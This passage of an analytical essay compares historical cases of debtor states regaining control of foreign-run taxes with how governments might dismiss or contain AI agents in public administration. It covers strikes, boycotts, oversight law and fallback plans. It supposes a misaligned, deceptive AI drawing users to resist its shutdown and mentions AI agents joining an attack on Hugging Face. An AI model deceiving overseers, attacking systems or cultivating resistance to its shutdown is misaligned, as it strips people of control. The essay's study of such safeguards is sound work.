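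Jedlička imagines two camps. One might be people whose income depends on AI, such as employees of AI companies and the firms that serve them, who would defend it. The other would be people who mostly experienced AI as lost work or lost freedom. In Robinson's terms, the first camp would supply the local collaborators. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of China's economy. That makes a worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

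The "social singularity" of his title is the point at which people's expectation of very advanced AI makes them react strongly enough to redirect its development, possibly before such AI exists. He compares it to a bank run, in which depositors who wrongly believe that a bank will fail can make it fail.

He concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also grants that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them. He offers his historical cases as aids to thought and does not estimate how likely resistance is to succeed.

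Jedlička mainly shows that people will probably resist, and Kulveit and colleagues mainly argue that resistance will lose its effect, so both could be right. When the Luddites broke machines, the British government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the mills kept their machines. The Swing rioters did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, but many farmers had never been keen on machines that took winter work from labourers whom the parish then had to support.

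Jedlička's best point is that before any state has automated police, the officials, soldiers and engineers who would have to put down a revolt are still people, and some would sympathise with it. But grievances may come late. A strike would do the most damage while AI merely helps workers, when they have little reason to strike over it. By the time AI has taken their jobs, their employers already have a substitute for them.

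### Where people are still needed

AI systems run on hardware that people make, install and repair. A handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips, and they depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Learning this work takes years, so the people who do it are hard to replace. But if they all stopped tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep working, so their refusal would limit the growth of AI long before it interrupted any service.

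Electricity is the opposite case. If power grid engineers stopped work, data centres could fail within days, along with hospitals and water pumps. A grid strike is therefore a very powerful threat, but most people would not want anyone to carry it out, and many countries restrict strikes in such services.

Automation has also reduced the effect some of these workers can have by withholding their labour. When the largest union at Samsung Electronics, one of the main makers of memory chips, went on strike in July 2024, the company said production continued without disruption, though the union disputed this. Other physical work, such as wiring a new data centre or replacing a cooling pump, still requires people. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots would still need significant technical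 progress to match people at all physical tasks.

The people who build AI may be the best placed to slow it. In July 2026, AI company staff published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing a letter doesn't withhold any work, so its force depends on what the signatories would do if their employers ignored it and on how soon those employers could replace them. Few researchers know how to train the largest models, and their departure would once have stalled a company for months.

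In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. If the trend is real, the company's researchers lost some of their bargaining power in those six months.

The figure comes from the company itself, which used its own models to make the ratings, and "led" includes work that people supervised. It also doesn't measure how much work would be lost in a walkout. If the remaining 74 per cent includes deciding what to study and noticing when a result is wrong, the researchers could still halt most of the work, as in the first row of the table. If Claude could do those tasks slightly less well, the researchers' absence would matter much less. Anthropic could learn more by having one team stop work for a fortnight and recording which projects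 stalled.

Staff can withhold their silence as well as their labour. An engineer who leaves can tell a regulator or a newspaper what the company is doing, and an AI system cannot easily replace that testimony. Such people could threaten a misaligned AI even if it no longer needed their work.

### Buying and voting

If companies and governments no longer needed most people's labour, people could still refuse to buy. The Iranian boycott is encouraging because it relied on smokers refusing to buy tobacco, not on workers refusing to work. But those smokers were the monopoly's customers, and taxpayers don't buy the AI agents that assess their taxes. If a taxpayer cancelled his own chatbot subscription, the tax agency would keep using the same provider.

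The effect of a consumer boycott also depends on how much of the economy's output households buy. If they buy 70%, halving their purchases removes 35% of total demand. If AI firms come to buy mostly from one another and households buy only 10%, the same boycott removes 5%. Households would also need income that the other side could not cut off. State payments funded by taxes on AI firms may depend on how recipients behave.

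Consumers may not want to boycott AI. Jedlička reports a study in which children formed strong bonds with robots in their homes within days, even though the robots could not speak. People attached to an AI companion or tutor might campaign against anyone who tried to switch it off. That would give the provider, or a misaligned AI behind the product, willing support that few foreign tax collectors ever had.

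Unlike a strike or a boycott, a vote withholds nothing by itself. It changes who has the right to give orders, but someone must still obey them. Greek voters rejected their lenders' terms in 2015 and Greek officials recognised the result, but the banks still lacked cash. If AI systems ran the ministries, an election would have practical effect only if those systems obeyed the new government as readily as the old one.

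Votes evidently can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Pensioners do little paid work, and most could not call an effective strike, yet governments in rich democracies are very reluctant to cut their pensions. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and who have parents of their own, so they have allies with labour to withhold. A population in which nobody worked would have no such allies.

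Voters could also use their power early to keep some people hard to replace. A parliament might require a human official to sign every large payment and give her a legal right to refuse. In the formula, the law would keep r low for that task, however capable the machines became. The official would need the training and time to understand what she was signing, and protection against losing pay or position if she refused. A later parliament could repeal the law, but while it lasted, anyone who wanted to misuse the payment system would need the cooperation of people who could refuse.

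## How debtor states regained control

A law that keeps people hard to replace works best if a government passes it before handing over the work. Turkey, China and Egypt had already lost control of important taxes or customs duties. All three regained it, but the time and sacrifice required differed greatly.

### Turkey: a war, then thirty years of bargaining

Besides its debts, the Ottoman Empire had to contend with the capitulations, old agreements with foreign states. Under them, foreigners answered to their own consuls' courts and escaped many taxes, and the government needed the foreign powers' consent to raise customs duties.

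1. In September 1914, with the European powers at war with one another, the government announced that it would abolish the capitulations. Even Germany, which had secretly become its ally in August, protested.
2. The empire entered the war that autumn and stopped paying its foreign debt. French investors held 62 per cent of the debt and German investors 29 per cent, according to Lynch (1949), in *Turkey's External Public Debt History*, a World Bank staff study, so the two largest groups of creditors were now enemies.
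3. The empire lost the war. The Treaty of Sèvres (1920) would have restored the capitulations and put the budget under a British, French and Italian commission.
4. A nationalist government in Ankara rejected that treaty and by 1922 had driven out the Greek army. Britain and France did not want another war to impose it.
5. At Lausanne in July 1923, the powers accepted "the complete abolition of the Capitulations in Turkey in every respect", in the words of the copy in the Qatar Digital Library.

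The Lausanne treaty divided the Ottoman debt among the states that had taken over Ottoman territory. Turkey's share was about 65 per cent. The financial clauses allowed the League of Nations to let international bodies collect pledged taxes in the other states, but not in Turkey (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Lausanne Peace Treaty Part II Financial Clauses*). Creditors could now only ask Turkey for money that Turkish officials had collected. A minister told the Commons that by December 1925 Palestine, which Britain governed, was the only one of the states to have paid the debt council anything (Hansard, 1925).

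Turkey agreed in 1928 to pay 2 million gold liras a year, rising to 3.4 million by 1952. In 1930, during the world depression, it cut its payments to a third. In 1933 the bondholders accepted new bonds worth about 8.6 million liras in place of a claim of 107.5 million. Interest on the new bonds, at 7.5 per cent, was about 640,000 liras a year. From 1936 Turkey paid half of that in its own currency, which the creditors had to spend on Turkish goods, and in 1940 it stopped recognising the debt council. It made its last payment in 1954. Lynch warned that the Turkish figures were not clear enough for complete confidence, but Turkey's payments clearly fell.

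Regaining control had other drawbacks for Turkey. It gave up its claim to gold that Germany and Austria had handed over after the war. The blogger darionavaro notes in *Ottoman Foreign Debt* that Turkey could not borrow abroad before 1930. Nobody could recommend Turkey's method, because the wars of 1914–22 killed millions of people in Anatolia, including the victims of the Armenian genocide. Foreign control of taxes was a small part of what people were fighting over.

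### China: new tariffs and the same collectors

From the 1840s, treaties held most Chinese import duties to about 5 per cent, so even an honest customs service could raise only limited revenue. In June 1928 the Nationalist government in Nanjing took Beijing and could claim to speak for the whole country. On 25 July the United States accepted China's right to set its own duties by signing the *Treaty regulating tariff relations between the United States and China* (Office of the Historian). Britain followed in December. Japan, the last important holdout, signed in May 1930, after China agreed to keep duties on some Japanese goods low for three years.

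The powers could sign separately. Each treaty promised equal treatment, so American traders risked little when their government signed first, and each signature made it harder for the remaining powers to justify refusing.

At the same time, the Nationalists took more control of the customs service. After the Beijing government dismissed Aglen, the inspector general, the British minister backed Aglen's choice of successor, A. H. F. Edwardes. The Nationalists preferred Frederick Maze, who was also British but friendlier to them. Edwardes resigned on the last day of 1928. Maze swore loyalty to the Nationalist party, an oath that a British newspaper in Shanghai called humiliating. On 1 February 1929, the day the new tariff took effect, he opened a head office in Nanjing. According to The Spectator (1929), there would have been chaos if the post had been vacant that day.

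Customs revenue rose from 179 million Chinese dollars in the year to June 1929 to 370 million in the year to June 1932. The falling value of silver, China's currency, explains some of the increase, but higher duties clearly raised substantial revenue too. China could not spend all of it freely because it kept servicing the old loans. In the early 1930s, debt payments made up between 24 and 35 per cent of government spending.

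The seizure of the Tianjin customs house in 1930 suggests what would have happened if the Chinese government had seized the whole customs service. That June, two warlords fighting the Nationalist government took over the customs house, which collected more revenue than any other in the country except one, and put an English journalist, Bertram Lenox Simpson, in charge. Maze, the inspector general, declared the port closed and redirected shipping. Simpson reopened the customs house anyway, reportedly threatening to shoot Chinese staff who left, and foreign governments quietly let their merchants use it. It ran for about three months, until another warlord took the city for the Nationalists. Unknown gunmen then killed Simpson. A port could evidently operate for a while without the inspector general, but only because some staff stayed and traders accepted its papers.

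### Egypt: recovery by instalments

France had given up most of its power over Egypt's budget in 1904, and Britain recognised Egypt as independent in 1922. But the capitulations, the foreign powers' treaty rights in Egypt, still capped customs duties at 8 per cent, and most other new taxes on foreigners needed those powers' unanimous consent. Egypt could set its own tariff from 1930, once the last of the old commercial treaties had expired, but it still could not freely tax or try foreigners.

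After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, Britain needed a friendly Egypt beside the Suez Canal, so in a 1936 treaty it promised to help end the capitulations. In May 1937, twelve foreign states agreed at Montreux, Switzerland, to end them.

The powers gave up their rights at once but kept the Mixed Tribunals for a twelve-year transition. The judges and staff kept their posts, according to Qatar Digital Library's *Egypt. Abolition of Capitulations in Montreux Conference and Convention 1937*, and any case still open on the last day would pass to the Egyptian courts at the stage it had reached, without new fees. According to a British report in the same collection, France accepted the twelve years without intermediate stages in return for Egypt's promise to negotiate with France about the future rights of French residents before it negotiated with anyone else.

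Britain and Egypt abolished the debt commission, the Caisse, on 17 July 1940, a month after France surrendered to Germany and Italy declared war on Britain. Egypt had kept up its payments for decades, so the commissioners had little left to protect. In 1943 Egypt converted its remaining foreign debt into domestic bonds. By the end of the war Britain owed Egypt roughly £400 million for supplies and services to its troops. The last Mixed Tribunal closed in 1949, and the last British soldiers left the canal in 1956.

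### What the three had to work with

| | Turkey | China | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal claim | A state that had always signed its own treaties | The same | Weak until 1922, then an independent kingdom with reserved British powers |
| Local staff | Thousands of trained tax clerks, few senior managers | Qualified officers whom the service had refused to promote | Egyptian officials and judges working beside foreigners |
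| What weakened the controllers | A war between the main creditors | Powers that signed one by one, and Britain's wish for good relations | Italy's threat to Britain, then the Second World War |
| Time | 9 years to end the privileges, 40 to the last debt payment | About 2 years for the tariff, 20 more for a Chinese head of customs | 27 years from independence to the last Mixed Tribunal |
| Main cost | War, and years without foreign loans | Continued payment of old loans | Delay, with British troops still in the country |

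Formal sovereignty was not enough by itself for a debtor state to regain control of its finances. The bey of Tunisia and the sultan of Morocco kept their thrones, but France governed both countries, and they regained their finances only with independence in 1956. Sovereignty did give a government a legal claim to assert when its foreign controllers were in trouble. The Ottoman government could announce the end of the capitulations in 1914 because nobody disputed that it was the party to them.

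The outside shock looks more important, and a government cannot plan it. Boycotts and nationalist movements made foreign privileges harder to maintain in China and Egypt too, so outside events don't fully explain the concessions. But in all three cases the biggest concession came when at least one controlling power needed the debtor's friendship or was in no position for another fight.

### Conditions for dismissing an AI administrator

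The finance ministry with AI tax agents starts from a better legal position than any of these states, since it can end a contract without a war. Its difficulty would be collecting taxes without the agents. Turkey's new government inherited clerks who had collected the salt tax for years, and China had officers ready for promotion. The ministry likewise needs inspectors who have recently assessed a large firm themselves, and a few who have run an office. A retired inspector's knowledge goes out of date each time parliament changes the tax code.

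Those people also need records they can use. Chinese customs officers filed standard reports, and so many of the service's papers from 1854 to 1949 survive that Horowitz wrote his history to introduce a published collection of them. The record of the service's leaders' private dealings has more gaps. In 1930 Maze's London representative told him he had removed all their confidential letters from the office files. AI agents may keep far more complete records, but these won't help the ministry if ten million case files refer to scores that only the agents can interpret. A usable file would contain the firm's documents, the rule that applied and the arithmetic, so that a clerk could redo the assessment without the system.

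The right to dismiss should belong to one office. Egypt needed the agreement of twelve states to change its taxes on foreigners. If tax, customs and pensions share one system under one contract, the tax agency may likewise be unable to leave until the other two are ready.

A fallback also needs a realistic trial. The three months in Tianjin revealed more than a plan could have, because merchants had to decide whether to accept the papers. For a tax agency, a realistic trial would mean extending the one-week rehearsal in one district to a full filing season, without the AI agents or the provider's engineers.

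Finally, the government has to get through the years of low revenue. Suppose, as before, that an agency without inspectors collects 50, 60, 70 and 80 in the four years after it drops its agents. If the government can cut its spending to 70 a year, it is short by 20 in the first year and 10 in the second, so it needs 30 in savings or loans. If it can cut only to 90, it needs 100 over the four years. If the agency had kept a small team able to train others at once, revenue might have started at 65 and then reached 75, and a government spending 70 would have needed only 5.

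Debtor states had an advantage over a ministry that relies on AI agents. When the Ottoman government stopped paying its creditors, it had more money to spend, because about half of the revenue it expected in 1914 was due to pass through the debt administration. A ministry that dismisses its AI agents saves only their fee and immediately loses revenue.

### What current rules require

Financial regulators have gone furthest. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. For each outside computing service that supports a critical or important function, a firm must have a tested plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business. The plan must identify alternatives and set out how to move the data to another supplier or take the work in-house. Firms must also test their continuity plans at least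 once a year. British banks and insurers had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could keep important services within limits they had set themselves during a severe but plausible disruption.

Neither set of rules requires people to be able to do the work. A bank that could switch AI suppliers overnight might satisfy its regulator without employing anyone who could assess a loan. The rules also do not cover tax agencies.

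The EU's AI Act is closer to a right of dismissal. It will require systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that a human overseer can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems will have to choose overseers with the necessary competence and authority, but the Act does not require organisations to be able to keep operating once the system is stopped. According to its preamble, systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems, so these duties might not apply to the tax agents.

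Advice on manual work has come mostly from cybersecurity. In October 2025 the British government and its National Cyber Security Centre urged companies to plan for working without their computers and to keep the plans on paper. In April, an attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer had stopped its online orders for about six weeks, and the company expected to lose around £300 million in profit. Its shops stayed open, partly because staff could do some tasks by hand. A similar rule for public services could, for example, require an agency to prove every year that it can pay a set share of pensions for a month with its AI systems switched off.

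### Weaknesses an AI may not share

Debtor states gained openings when their foreign controllers grew old, quarrelled or went to war. Hart's long rule over the Chinese customs ended when his health failed, and the contest to succeed Aglen gave the Nationalists a chance to choose Maze. AI companies also replace their models often, sometimes more than once a year. A ministry could treat each new version as an appointment that it may refuse, and keep the old one until its own staff have tested the successor. It loses this option if the provider installs updates automatically.

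Foreign administrators also employed people with loyalties of their own. When Japan's client state of Manchukuo took over the customs houses of north-east China in 1932, the staff could choose which service to join. *Cosmopolitan collaboration and wartime collaborationism* (Chang and Kao, 2024) follows several Japanese employees through the crisis. Fukumoto Jinzaburo, the commissioner at Dairen, secretly passed information to his Chinese colleagues and tried to arrange for Manchukuo to pay a share of China's foreign debts. The Nationalist government did not accept the plan or fully trust him, and he ended up in the Manchukuo service. Yoshida Goro refused to join that service and returned to Shanghai, where Maze trusted him with the code for secret telegrams.

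A government recovering control from people can hope that one of them will act as Yoshida did. Copies of one misaligned model would be much less likely to do so, although a few of OpenAI's agents did refuse to join the attack on Hugging Face. A ministry could keep the model and retrain it, much as a government might hire the old staff, but it would need some way to tell whether the unwanted goals had gone. The same problem makes it risky to copy Egypt, which kept foreign judges in office for twelve years. That was sensible when the worst the judges were likely to do was defend their old privileges. A ministry that suspected its agents of deception would want them out of the payment system within days, and could manage that only if it had prepared.

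Debtor states mostly benefited from waiting, because their controllers' rivalries and wars kept creating openings while local staff gained experience. Waiting may have the opposite effect with AI, because the systems improve each year while inspectors retire. A government that waits for a good moment could become less able to leave the arrangement.

An AI's dependence on hardware gives governments a means of control that the Ottomans lacked. The debt council could have kept its accounts in any office, but an AI system needs constant electricity and replacement chips every few years. A government can cut the power to a data centre on its own territory if essential services such as hospitals do not depend on the same building. If the system runs abroad, the government can only block the connection and rely on a fallback that may not work.
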